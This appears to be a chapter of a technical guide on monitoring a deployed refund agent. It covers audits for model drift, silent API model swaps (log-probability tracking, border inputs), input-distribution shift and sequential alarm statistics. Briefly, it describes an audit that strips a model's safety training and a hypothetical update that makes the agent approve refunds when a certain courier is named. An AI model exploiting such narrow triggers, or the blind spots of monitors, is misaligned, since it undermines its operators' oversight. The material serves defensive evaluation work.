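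All these calculations assume that the shop fixes the number of probes in advance. If it checks the results after every fifty probes and stops at the first significant difference, its false alarm rate will exceed the stated 5%. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that lets the operator check the results at any time without raising the false alarm rate.

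The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money. The old and new versions each answer a prompt, and a scoring program rates both answers between 0 and 1. A small neural network, trained on the earlier rounds, bets on how the two scores will differ. After each round the gambler's wealth W becomes

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

where b and b′ are the old and new versions' scores, φ is the network's betting function, and ε is a tolerance that the operator sets. If the two versions behave the same, no way of betting makes a profit on average, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. The operator raises the alarm at 20 units and keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, however often it looks.

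Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning and saved ten versions of each along the way. They compared every version with its original, using a program that scores toxic language. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of attempts, using up to 2,000 prompts per attempt. Larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

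The tolerance is useful because, with enough probes, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Richter and colleagues set it by measuring a change they considered harmless. In one experiment, they measured how much new sampling settings changed the same model's toxicity scores. In a translation experiment, they measured the difference between using a plain prompt and one with worked examples. With the translation tolerance, the test still distinguished Llama 3 from a better translation model in nearly every attempt after 100 prompts. The shop could set its own tolerance by rewording its agent's system prompt without altering the rules and measuring how much the agent's scores change.

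The test requires the old version's answers to the same prompts and a program that can score the behaviour in question. It detects shifts across the whole run of prompts, so Richter and colleagues warn that it will miss highly isolated changes. For example, if an update makes the agent approve any refund when the customer mentions a particular courier, but almost none of the prompts mention that courier, the gambler's wealth will barely change.

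## Deciding when to test again

A full battery of tests costs money and takes staff time, so the shop can't run it after every conversation. The shop needs to run it when somebody has changed the system, when a cheap check suggests an unannounced change, or when enough time has passed since the last run.

### After a known change

The shop should run the battery before any change to the deployed system reaches customers, whether that is a new model version, an edited prompt, a new tool or a rewritten refund document. It should test small edits too, because even Anthropic's short instruction on message length lowered two models' scores. For a corrected document, a reasonable compromise is to run every probe that depends on it and a random sample of the rest.

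A change can prompt a retest only if the testers hear about it. Someone who corrects the refund document on a Friday afternoon may not think of this as changing an AI system. The shop can have a program compare the live configuration with the saved record every night and start the battery if they differ. It should also read its provider's release notes. Chauvin and colleagues found that in January 2026 Together AI, which hosts openly available models, redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model and said so in its public changelog. Customers who still requested the old model would have received answers from the new one.

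If the shop changes only its refund rules, a smaller run is enough. The shop can rescore the saved responses and run only the new probes it writes for the new limit.

### Checking for changes that nobody announced

Running a whole benchmark several times a day is an expensive way to watch for silent changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. DailyBench did not have to pay for an agent, a simulated shop or a grader.

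Testers can use fewer resources by checking only whether the model behind the interface still produces text with the same probabilities as before. They don't need correct answers to compare against, so the prompts can be short and even meaningless.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of text. The operator picks about 25 prompts and collects roughly ten answers to each from both a trusted version of the model and the service it wants to check. To find out whether a service has changed over time, the operator can use earlier answers from the same service as the trusted sample.

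The next step is to measure how alike the answers are. For two answers to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the samples, a form of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

distance = (average k within the old sample) + (average k within the new sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples)

If both samples come from the same model, answers from different samples are as alike on average as answers from the same sample, so the distance is close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same sample match at 12 of 50 positions on average, whichever sample they come from, but two answers from different samples match at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the operator pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates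 the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a distance of 6 or more, the difference is significant.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models that they had altered in ways a provider might. They stored the weights of some copies at lower precision, which saves money, and added a hidden watermark to the text that others produced. With 250 answers from each version, the test detected the typical alteration in 77.4% of attempts. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

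Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. All 31 supposedly ran Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, so the researchers could produce the trusted answers themselves. Eleven endpoints gave significantly different answers from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the cost of hourly audits would add up.

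Researchers still use the method. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models, and found that one service's "GPT-5" was statistically distinguishable from the real one. The paper also warns that passing the test does not prove a service is honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

### Log-probability tracking

A returned token reveals little about the probabilities that produced it. An operator who sees only tokens would need to sample nearly 10,000 times from each version to detect a rise in one token's probability from 50% to 52%, by the formula in the previous section. Some services will return the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens as natural logarithms, so that 50% appears as −0.69.

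These numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests, for the hardware reasons described at the start, so the operator cannot simply check whether they are equal. The method of Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and save the log probabilities. Repeat this about ten times.
2. Do the same later.
3. Average each token's log probability within each set. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value in that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
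4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
5. Compare the result with random splits of the pooled replies, as in Model Equality Testing.

For example, if three tokens average −0.40, −1.60 and −2.90 in the first set and −0.55, −1.35 and −2.90 in the second, the differences are 0.15, 0.25 and 0, and the test statistic is 0.13.

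To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise, with changes ranging from tiny to drastic. They scored each method by its AUC, here the probability that comparing an altered model with the original gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself, so guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.878 for a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, sampling once an hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for the algebra questions.

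They also sampled 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour, for more than four months in total, and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. This works out at 0.86 per endpoint per year, but most endpoints had none, including all 19 of OpenAI's, and 34 of the 37 affected openly available models. No provider confirmed a change. Two replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply. The rate is therefore a rough guide to how often something changes behind an interface, and it doesn't measure how often customers would notice.

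The method's main drawback is that few services support it. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

### B3IT

Chauvin and colleagues designed B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) for services that return only text. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

The softmax formula explains why these inputs are so sensitive. If only two tokens matter and their raw scores differ by d, the leading token has probability

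p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose the two tokens are tied and a tiny update gives one of them a logit lead of 0.01. At T = 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a very large number of requests to detect. At T = 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. An operator who used to see both tokens now almost always sees the same one, and can detect the change with a handful of requests.

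Lowering the temperature helps only when there is a tie. If one token already leads by 2, an update that extends its lead to 2.01 has no visible effect at T = 0.001, because that token appears every time before and after. For a small change δ in the lead, the strength of the evidence from one request is approximately

p(1 − p) × (δ/T)²

When two tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the evidence grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token clearly leads, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like e^(−d/T), much faster than 1/T² grows, so the evidence shrinks to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general result for any number of tied tokens.

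Exact ties are common, though they should almost never occur if scores can take any value. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and small fluctuations on servers.

The operator can find border inputs by trial and error alone, sending many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature the service allows and keeping those that produce more than one first token. If two tokens are equally likely, a prompt gives the same one all three times with probability 1/4, so three attempts find 75% of these ties and two would find only half. The third attempt is worthwhile unless more than three-quarters of the prompts are ties, in which case four attempts would be better. The operator then sends each border input another 50 times to record how often each token appears.

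In its strictest form, the test reports a change if any first token appears in only one of the two samples. With three new requests, this would raise far too many false alarms, because an unchanged model would return the same one of its two tied tokens all three times in a quarter of tests. Chauvin and colleagues instead used five border inputs in their experiments and averaged the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new frequencies. For an evenly tied input on an unchanged model, this distance averages 0.25 with three requests. It rises to 0.5 if an update makes the model always return one of the two tied tokens, and to 1 if the model always returns a new token.

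On altered copies of nine open models, B3IT scored an AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model Equality Testing, also run at temperature zero, scored 0.61 at a similar cost and reached 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT scored 0.87 even on models fine-tuned for a single step.

Chauvin and colleagues then searched 131 cheap live endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they counted models that have to reason first. To look for changes, they instead used an earlier list of 93 endpoints, of which 53 had border inputs. They checked those 53 once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Only one was directly confirmed, the Mistral replacement that Together AI had announced.

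B3IT may work on a model through one service but not through another. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the search found about fifty border inputs through Anthropic's service but none in nearly 15,000 requests through Amazon's. The method also fails if a service hides a model's reasoning, because the operator can't see the first token of the reasoning. After a real change, the operator usually has to find new border inputs, because one model's border inputs are barely more likely than other prompts to work on a different model.

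### A detected change may be harmless

All three methods show that a model's output probabilities have changed, but not that its behaviour has become worse. On one of the 189 endpoints, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors think this was a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system of their own, Stability Monitor, in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. In December 2025, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail that customers may not have noticed. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to different hardware.

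The size of the measured change doesn't help much either. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between their distance measure and differences in accuracy on programming problems (R² = 0.39). Two versions that both fail nearly every problem can be far apart by that measure because they fail in different ways. For the shop, the letter "x" is even less informative, because the reply has nothing to do with refunds.

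A check that finds no change can also be misleading. It tests the model without the shop's own documents, tools and memory, and it can miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's routing error sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, a B3IT check of 15 requests would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one misrouted request.

The shop should therefore treat an alert as a reason to run the battery. It can repeat the cheap check first, because a temporary fault may already have passed, but it should record the time of the alert either way. If the battery shows no important difference, the shop can save new reference samples for the cheap check while keeping the battery's original baseline.

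### Choosing an interval

The third reason to test again is that time has passed. Testing on a regular schedule can catch changes that the other two triggers miss, such as a live tool that has started returning different data.

The interval determines how long a harmful change goes unnoticed. Suppose the shop tests every Δ days, each test detects the change with probability p, and the change begins at a random moment between two tests. The next test is then Δ/2 days away on average. Each test that misses the change adds another Δ days, and the average number of misses is (1 − p)/p. The average delay is therefore

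Δ/2 + Δ(1 − p)/p = Δ(1/p − 1/2)

A weekly test with 80% power detects a change an average of 7 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 5.25 days after it occurs. If the agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and its failure rate rises from 1.7% to 3.1%, as in the first example, customers experience 140 extra failures a day, or about 735 before a test detects the change.

| Interval between tests | Average delay | Extra failures before detection | Expected false alarms per year |
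|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.75 days | 105 | 18 |
| 7 days | 5.25 days | 735 | 2.6 |
| 28 days | 21 days | 2,940 | 0.65 |

These figures assume 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a rise from 1.7% to 3.1% with that power takes about 1,870 independent probes per run. The shop's 600-probe battery in the previous section has 36% power, so a weekly test with it would take about 16 days on average to detect the rise.

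They also assume that the tests are independent, so that a change missed this week has the same chance of detection next week. This is often too optimistic. If the battery contains no forged photographs, it will miss a weakness to them however often it is run. Reusing one saved baseline also makes the results less independent, because every comparison shares the baseline's chance error.

The right interval depends on traffic and on how much harm each failure does. A shop with 100 conversations a day would have about seven extra failures in 5.25 days, and might reasonably test once a month unless a law or contract requires more frequent testing. The shop could also run some probes more often than others, for example by checking every night whether the agent reveals another customer's address and running the rest of the battery every week.

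Splitting the same number of probes into more frequent tests helps the shop little unless it combines the results. If it ran 267 probes a day instead of 1,870 a week, each daily test would have only about an 18% chance of detecting the rise. The average delay would fall slightly, from 5.25 to 4.9 days, but expected false alarms would increase from 2.6 to 18 a year.

### The cost of looking every week

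Even the weekly schedule produces too many false alarms. If nothing changes and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the shop has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year of 52 independent tests. Tests that share a baseline are not fully independent, which lowers this chance but makes false alarms more likely to cluster.

Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied a monitor that compares a language-model grader with fixed human scores. A common approach applies a 5% significance test to the most recent scores every time a new one arrives. In Li's experiments, this raised an alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

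A simple remedy is to repeat every significant test immediately, including the baseline, and raise an alarm only if the second result is also significant. This lowers the false-alarm rate of each weekly test to 0.25%, and the chance of a false alarm in a year to about 12%. It also reduces the power from 80% to 64%, so the average delay in detecting a change increases from 5.25 to 7.4 days.

### Alpha-spending

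*Alpha-spending* limits the total chance of a false alarm, called alpha, over the whole year. Statisticians developed it for clinical trials, in which doctors want to look at the results several times before the trial ends. Each look uses up part of alpha.

The simplest version divides the 5% equally among the tests. With 52 weekly tests, the shop would raise an alarm only if p is below 0.05/52, or about 0.001. The chance of any false alarm during the year is then at most 5%, even if the tests are related. The shop could instead reserve a larger share for the weeks before Christmas, if it decides this in advance. Clinical trials can use less strict thresholds because each analysis includes all the earlier data, and statisticians can calculate how much the analyses overlap.

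A weekly test that had 80% power at the 5% level has only about 31% at this stricter level, so the average delay grows to about 19 days. The shop would need 2.2 times as many probes to restore the 80%. The guarantee also covers only one year. A shop that wants to monitor indefinitely has to either allow itself a new 5% every year or divide a single 5% into ever smaller shares.

### E-values

The betting test of Richter and colleagues, described in the previous section, doesn't require the operator to fix the number of looks in advance. It uses *e-values*, numbers that are never negative and average at most 1 if nothing has changed. If each new e-value meets this condition whatever the earlier results were, the operator can multiply them together, and the chance that the product ever reaches 20 when nothing has changed is at most one in 20.

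The shop can build one from a likelihood ratio. Suppose the agent's normal failure rate on the battery is 2.0% and the shop wants to detect a rise to 3.5%. For each case, the shop divides the probability of the observed result if the failure rate were 3.5% by its probability if the rate were 2.0%. A failure multiplies the imaginary gambler's wealth by 0.035/0.020 = 1.75, and a pass multiplies it by 0.965/0.980, or about 0.985. If the rate is still 2.0%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.75 + 0.98 × 0.985 = 1, so the bet is fair.

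If the rate has risen to 3.5%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.035 × ln 1.75 + 0.965 × ln 0.985 ≈ 0.0047 per case

Wealth of 20 corresponds to a logarithm of 3.0, so the test needs about 3.0/0.0047, or 640 cases on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1. (The true figure is slightly higher, because the final failure usually carries the wealth past 20.)

This calculation assumes that the change came before the first bet. A later change takes longer to detect, because the gambler loses money in the meantime. While the agent still fails 2.0% of cases, the logarithm of the gambler's money falls by an average of 0.0039 per case. After 1,000 such cases it has typically fallen by about 3.9, which leaves about 2% of the original stake. If the failure rate then rises, the test needs nearly 1,500 more cases to detect the change, including about 835 to recover the loss.

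The shop can limit this by starting a new bet every month and raising the alarm at 240 instead of 20. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1/240 in any one month and at most 5% over twelve months.

A more serious problem is that the shop doesn't know the normal failure rate exactly. Its baseline of 12 failures in 600 probes is also compatible with a true rate of 3%. At that rate, the wealth would grow even if the agent never changed, and would reach 20 after about 1,600 cases on average. The shop can reduce this risk by collecting a larger baseline or by making the bet fair at a somewhat higher failure rate, as Li does. It can also run the old and new versions side by side, as Richter and colleagues do, which removes the need to know the normal rate.

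*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points out that e-values control false alarms under any unknown sampling scheme. The shop can therefore decide to send more disputed claims based on the results so far, but its bets must then use the normal failure rate for those claims.

Stability Monitor uses e-values to combine weak evidence from successive checks. Each check, typically run every few hours, sends 800 short requests and compares the replies with a baseline set. In tests on models that Leshin and colleagues hosted themselves, the system detected a new model version, different serving software and lower-precision weights at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Every check uses the same baseline set, so an unusual baseline affects them all, and the paper doesn't explain how the system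 allows for this.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page proposed a method in 1954 that deals with the quiet cases directly. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the logarithms of the same likelihood ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(likelihood ratio of case t))

For the shop, each failure adds 0.56 to the total and each pass subtracts 0.0154, so about 36 passes cancel one failure. The shop raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. While the agent behaves well, the total stays close to zero instead of falling far below it, however long that period lasts. With h = 3.0, the same 20 to 1 threshold as before, CUSUM therefore needs at most about 640 cases on average to detect a change after it happens.

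When the shop resets the CUSUM at zero, the 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm no longer holds. Each reset gives another chance of a false alarm, so a CUSUM that runs for long enough will certainly raise one. But if the cases are independent and the normal failure rate is correct, it will run for at least e^h cases on average before a false alarm.

This bound is very cautious. For h = 3.0 it guarantees an average of only 20 cases before a false alarm, whereas a standard approximation puts the actual average near 5,000, or less than three weeks at 1,870 probes a week. Raising h to 5.8 increases that average to about 100,000 cases, or roughly one false alarm a year. The average detection delay is then about 1,100 cases, or about four days if the shop spreads its probes evenly over the week. CUSUM is therefore faster than the weekly test and gives fewer false alarms, though the comparison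 somewhat overstates its advantage by treating the normal failure rate as known. The shop should also check the threshold by running the procedure on simulated results with a 2.0% failure rate.

The shop should also shuffle the probes, because if the battery always begins with disputed claims, the total will climb at the start of every run. Paraphrases of one situation can also trigger an alarm by themselves. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which treats monitoring language models as a problem of this kind, notes that the appropriate statistical model may be one in which each result depends on earlier ones.

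Li tested the Page–Hinkley detector, a close variant of CUSUM, after calibrating it on streams without a change. It stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected a real switch to a more lenient grader in only 8% of runs, whereas Li's own e-value method detected the switch in all 60. *E-detectors* start a new bet at every case and add up the wealth of all the bets. Like CUSUM, they can start afresh, but they don't require the exact probability of each result.

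| Method | Guarantee if nothing has changed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 5% tests | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, with no limit for the year | A fixed number of probes in each test |
| Alpha-spending | At most a 5% chance of any false alarm in the planned period | A plan for dividing the 5% before the first look |
| E-values | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm ever, however often the operator looks | Bets that are fair given all earlier results |
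| CUSUM | A minimum average number of cases before a false alarm | Independent cases and a correct normal failure rate |

E-values work well for checking whether a change on a known date, such as an update installed on Monday, has made the agent worse, because few quiet cases come before the change. For monitoring without an end date, CUSUM or an e-detector usually works better. After a false alarm, the shop resets the total to zero and continues. If the agent has changed and the shop accepts the new behaviour, it has to measure the new failure rate before restarting, or the test will keep raising alarms because it still uses the old rate.

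## Detecting a shift in live inputs

The shop has to compare the requests its agent receives now with earlier ones to notice when customers start asking for different things, because a fixed test battery cannot detect this. It also has to check that the battery still covers current requests.

### Counting requests by category

The simplest method is to sort a sample of requests into categories and count them. Banks do this to check whether today's loan applicants resemble the people on whom they built a credit model. They summarise the difference with the *population stability index*:

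PSI = Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ) × ln(qₖ / pₖ)

Here pₖ is the old share of category k and qₖ is the new one. When the shop's traffic moves from 90% routine and 10% disputed requests to 70% and 30%, the index is

(0.7 − 0.9) × ln(0.7/0.9) + (0.3 − 0.1) × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the customary thresholds for the index, which it attributes to Lewis. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial change, so the shop's 0.27 would narrowly raise an alarm. But these thresholds are only a convention. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical data, sets the upper one at 0.2, and Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use the thresholds without reference to error rates.

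A statistical test would account for sample size. If nothing has changed, the index still averages about (K − 1) × (1/n + 1/m) by chance, where K is the number of categories and n and m are the sizes of the two samples. With ten categories and 100 requests in each sample, the average is 0.18, and the index will pass 0.25 about one time in five. With two categories and 10,000 requests in each sample, any index above 0.0008 is significant at the 5% level. A fixed alarm level of 0.25 therefore causes false alarms when samples are small and misses real changes when they are large.

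The index also says little about harm, as these examples show. They assume that the agent handles coats and swimwear equally well.

| Change in traffic | Index | Live failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes rise from 10% to 30% | 0.27 | rises from 1.7% to 3.1% |
| Disputes rise from 10% to 20% | 0.08 | rises from 1.7% to 2.4% |
| Coats fall from 30% to 5% and swimwear rises from 5% to 30% | 0.90 | stays at 1.7% |

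Rare categories barely affect the index. If attempts to obtain another customer's address grow tenfold, from 0.1% of requests to 1%, the index reaches only 0.02. But if a category is empty in one of the two samples, the index is infinite. The index also cannot detect a change within a category, such as the arrival of forged delivery photographs among the disputes. The shop should check the count for each category as well as the index.

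### Letting a language model do the sorting

Nobody at the shop has time to sort thousands of conversations by hand, and privacy rules may forbid it. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft automates this sorting for the AI assistant in its office software. Inside a protected environment, a language model labels each session on 17 points, such as the user's intent, tone and desired output. A simple program adds four more labels, including the length and language of the request, and only the labels leave the environment.

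Levit and colleagues used the labels to compare a week of live requests for Excel documents with the test set that the product's developers had written by hand. Their score is 1 if every label has the same share in both sets, and 0 if the match is no better than after randomly reshuffling the test set's shares. The handwritten set scored 0.28. A synthetic set scored 0.92, as expected, because they had generated it from the live shares. A language model graded the Excel agent's accuracy from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.29 on the handwritten set and 3.71 on the synthetic one. The handwritten tests probably overstated the agent's accuracy, although machine-written requests may also differ from real ones in ways that the labels don't cover.

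A poor match between the battery and live traffic can be deliberate. The shop's battery contains far more fraud than its live traffic because the shop wants to test fraud closely. The shop can correct for this by weighting the results, but weighting cannot make up for a category that has no probes.

The labelling model can also create a false shift. If its provider updates it and the new version labels more complaints as "disputes", the counts will change even if the complaints haven't. The shop can keep a few hundred old conversations, where it has the right to, and have the model label them again every month. Any difference between the old and new labels comes from the labelling.

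### Measuring the distance between texts

Category counts reveal only shifts in the categories that somebody chose to count. The shop can instead compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. It can compare those of old and new messages using the maximum mean discrepancy, the formula that Gao and colleagues applied to models' answers. In their test k counted matching tokens, but here it measures how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the embeddings and σ sets how close two messages must be to count as similar. As before, random splits show whether chance could explain the result.

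This method can detect a change that no category covers, such as customers starting to paste in letters written by a chatbot. It is weak at detecting small groups of new requests. If a new kind of request makes up a share s of traffic and everything else stays the same, the discrepancy is s² times what it would be if every request were of the new kind. At 1% of traffic, that is a ten-thousandth. Embeddings can also miss details that matter. For example, a message about a return on day 14 and one about day 15 have nearly the same embeddings but need opposite answers. After a significant result, the shop still has to find out what has changed.

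In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how much real requests change, using the WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their main measure, MAUVE, also compares embeddings, with 1 meaning no difference. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other, while samples from earlier and later months scored 0.54 on average. Samples from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05, even though all the prompts were in English. A shop that opens in a new country should therefore expect a large shift immediately.

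### Training a classifier to tell old from new

The shop can also train a small classifier to tell old messages from new ones. It takes 2,000 messages from each period, trains the classifier on half of each set, and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time. With 2,000 test messages, an accuracy above about 51.8% is significant at the 5% level.

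Even a large shift produces only modest accuracy. When disputes grow from 10% to 30% of messages, the best strategy is to guess "new" for every dispute and "old" for every routine request. This strategy is right for 30% of the new messages and 90% of the old ones, or 60% overall, because most messages could have come from either period. If a new kind of request makes up 1% of traffic, the best possible accuracy is only 50.5%, and the shop would need about 62,000 test messages to detect the shift reliably.

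The classifier's main advantage is that the shop can read the messages it most confidently labels as new. If twenty of them mention a delivery photograph, a reader will notice the pattern. But the classifier will use any clue that distinguishes new messages from old ones, including dates, Christmas greetings and the names of this season's coats. The shop should remove the obvious clues before training and treat high accuracy as a reason to read messages, not as proof of a problem.

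### Predicting the new failure rate

Once the shop knows the new shares, it can estimate their effect without running new tests. Combining 70% routine and 30% disputed requests with the sandbox's failure rates of 1% and 8% gives the live failure rate of 3.1% calculated earlier. This method, called *reweighting*, in effect counts each old routine request 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 times and each old dispute 0.3/0.1 = 3 times. When there are no clear categories, the classifier can supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of old and new messages and gives a message a probability c of being new, the message's weight is c/(1 − c). A dispute is new with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, which again gives a weight of 3.

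Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few disputes now get large weights. Replaying 1,000 January conversations gives about as precise an estimate for June as 690 June conversations would. Reweighting also works only if the failure rate within each category has stayed the same, so it would not have predicted the effect of the forged photographs.

Reweighting fails completely for types of request that the sandbox has never contained. Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards, and in June 67% of requests are routine, 28% are disputes and 5% ask for a refund onto a gift card. With failure rates of 1% for routine requests and 8% for disputes, these two types contribute 0.67 × 1% + 0.28 × 8% = 2.9 percentage points to the overall failure rate, F. The weight for gift card requests would be 0.05 divided by zero, and there are no sandbox results to apply it to. The agent could fail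 on anywhere from 0% to 100% of these requests, so F lies between 2.9% and 7.9%.

The shop can easily hide this by accident. If the labelling model has no category for gift cards and files them under "routine", the shop will forecast an error rate of 3.0%. If the agent gets 40% of the gift card cases wrong, the true rate is 4.9%. The labelling model therefore needs a "none of these" category, and the shop should report the share of inputs in that category separately.

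### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

With enough traffic, the shop will detect some shift every week, but most shifts won't matter. The size of a shift is a poor predictor of its harm. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned small models on one set of prompts and tested them on another. A language model judged whether their answers were better than those of models fine-tuned on prompts like the test prompts. Models trained on older prompts lost 44% of these comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on prompts from a different group of users lost 87% and won 2%, although those prompts were slightly more similar to the test prompts by MAUVE score (0.61, against 0.54 for the older prompts). The test over time was easier because both models had trained on prompts from the earlier months, so the study's design explains part of the gap between 44% and 87%. The study's headline 73% loss is the average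 share of comparisons lost, not a fall in quality.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose to ignore the inputs and track the error itself. The operator works out an upper bound U on the normal failure rate and chooses a tolerance ε for how much worse the system may become. As checked cases come in, it keeps updating a lower bound L on the live failure rate, and it raises an alarm when

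L > U + ε

The lower bound comes from the same family of methods as e-values, so the operator can check it after every case without raising the false-alarm rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this by feeding distorted images to a classifier of handwritten digits. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently raise the error beyond the tolerance. Moving the digits did, though this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. A test based only on the inputs could have raised an alarm for all three.

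For the shop, about 1,800 checked requests from the time of release would put U near 2.2%. With a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, the alarm sounds when L passes 2.7%. If the true rate is now 3.1%, the shop needs more than 5,000 checked live cases for L to pass that threshold.

A late change takes much longer to detect if L tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began, as it does in the version for gradually changing traffic. After 90 days at 1.7%, the agent would have to fail at 3.1% for another 225 days before that average even reached 2.7%. Podkopaev and Ramdas's remedy is to start a new test at every time point, as the e-detectors described earlier do. This limits how often false alarms occur, but not the probability of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops this kind of monitoring and shows that it detects larger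 rises in error sooner.

### Conformal martingales

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a change in the mix of inputs is enough to explain the new results. It builds on *conformal martingales*. Whenever the shop learns the truth about a case, it gives the case a strangeness score, such as the amount of money wrongly refunded. The case's p-value is the share of cases with higher scores, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. As in the earlier betting tests, an imaginary gambler bets against this even spread, and a large profit is a sign of change.

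An ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm for any change, including harmless ones. WATCH avoids this by reweighting the old cases, using weights from a classifier like the one above. Suppose that among 1,000 old cases, 9 of the 900 routine ones and 8 of the 100 disputes cost the shop more than £40. A new case that costs £40 has an ordinary p-value of about 17/1,000, or 1.7%. The new weights raise it to (9 × 0.78 + 8 × 3)/1,000, or 3.1%, because such losses are less surprising when disputes are common. If the weights are right and only the mix has changed, the weighted p-values are still evenly spread and the gambler makes no profit.

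WATCH also runs a second, unweighted martingale on the inputs alone. Together they suggest a cause:

- If only the input martingale rises, the mix has changed in a way that reweighting can explain.
- If both rise, the new inputs are probably too unlike the old ones for reweighting to work, as with the gift cards.
- If only the weighted martingale rises, the same inputs now have different right answers, as after a change in the refund rules.

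The last pattern could also come from drift in the agent, so the shop should run its battery before blaming the rules.

On medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues found that an ordinary martingale raised an alarm after a harmless shift and WATCH did not. When the right answers changed, WATCH needed an average of 116 cases to detect it, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needed 537. The gap was much smaller between versions of the two methods that only limit how often false alarms occur, at 102 cases for WATCH and 111 for the other test. All these experiments used tabular data or images, not language models.

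The two methods can give different results for the shop. When disputes rise to 30%, the failure rate nearly doubles, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test will eventually raise an alarm. WATCH should not, because the new mix of requests fully explains the extra failures. That makes sense for the prediction systems WATCH was designed for, which can give a wider range of answers when the inputs get harder, but a refund agent has to approve or refuse. The shop therefore needs to track errors to learn that more customers are getting wrong decisions, and can use WATCH to find out whether the mix of requests is the reason.

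### When the right answer comes late or never

Both methods require checking which live responses were wrong. If it takes three weeks to establish whether a parcel arrived, any alarm will be at least three weeks late. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test still works when the results of these checks arrive in delayed batches, but the checked cases have to be representative. A shop that investigates only complaints will find refunds the agent wrongly refused but miss most of those it wrongly approved, because customers rarely report them.

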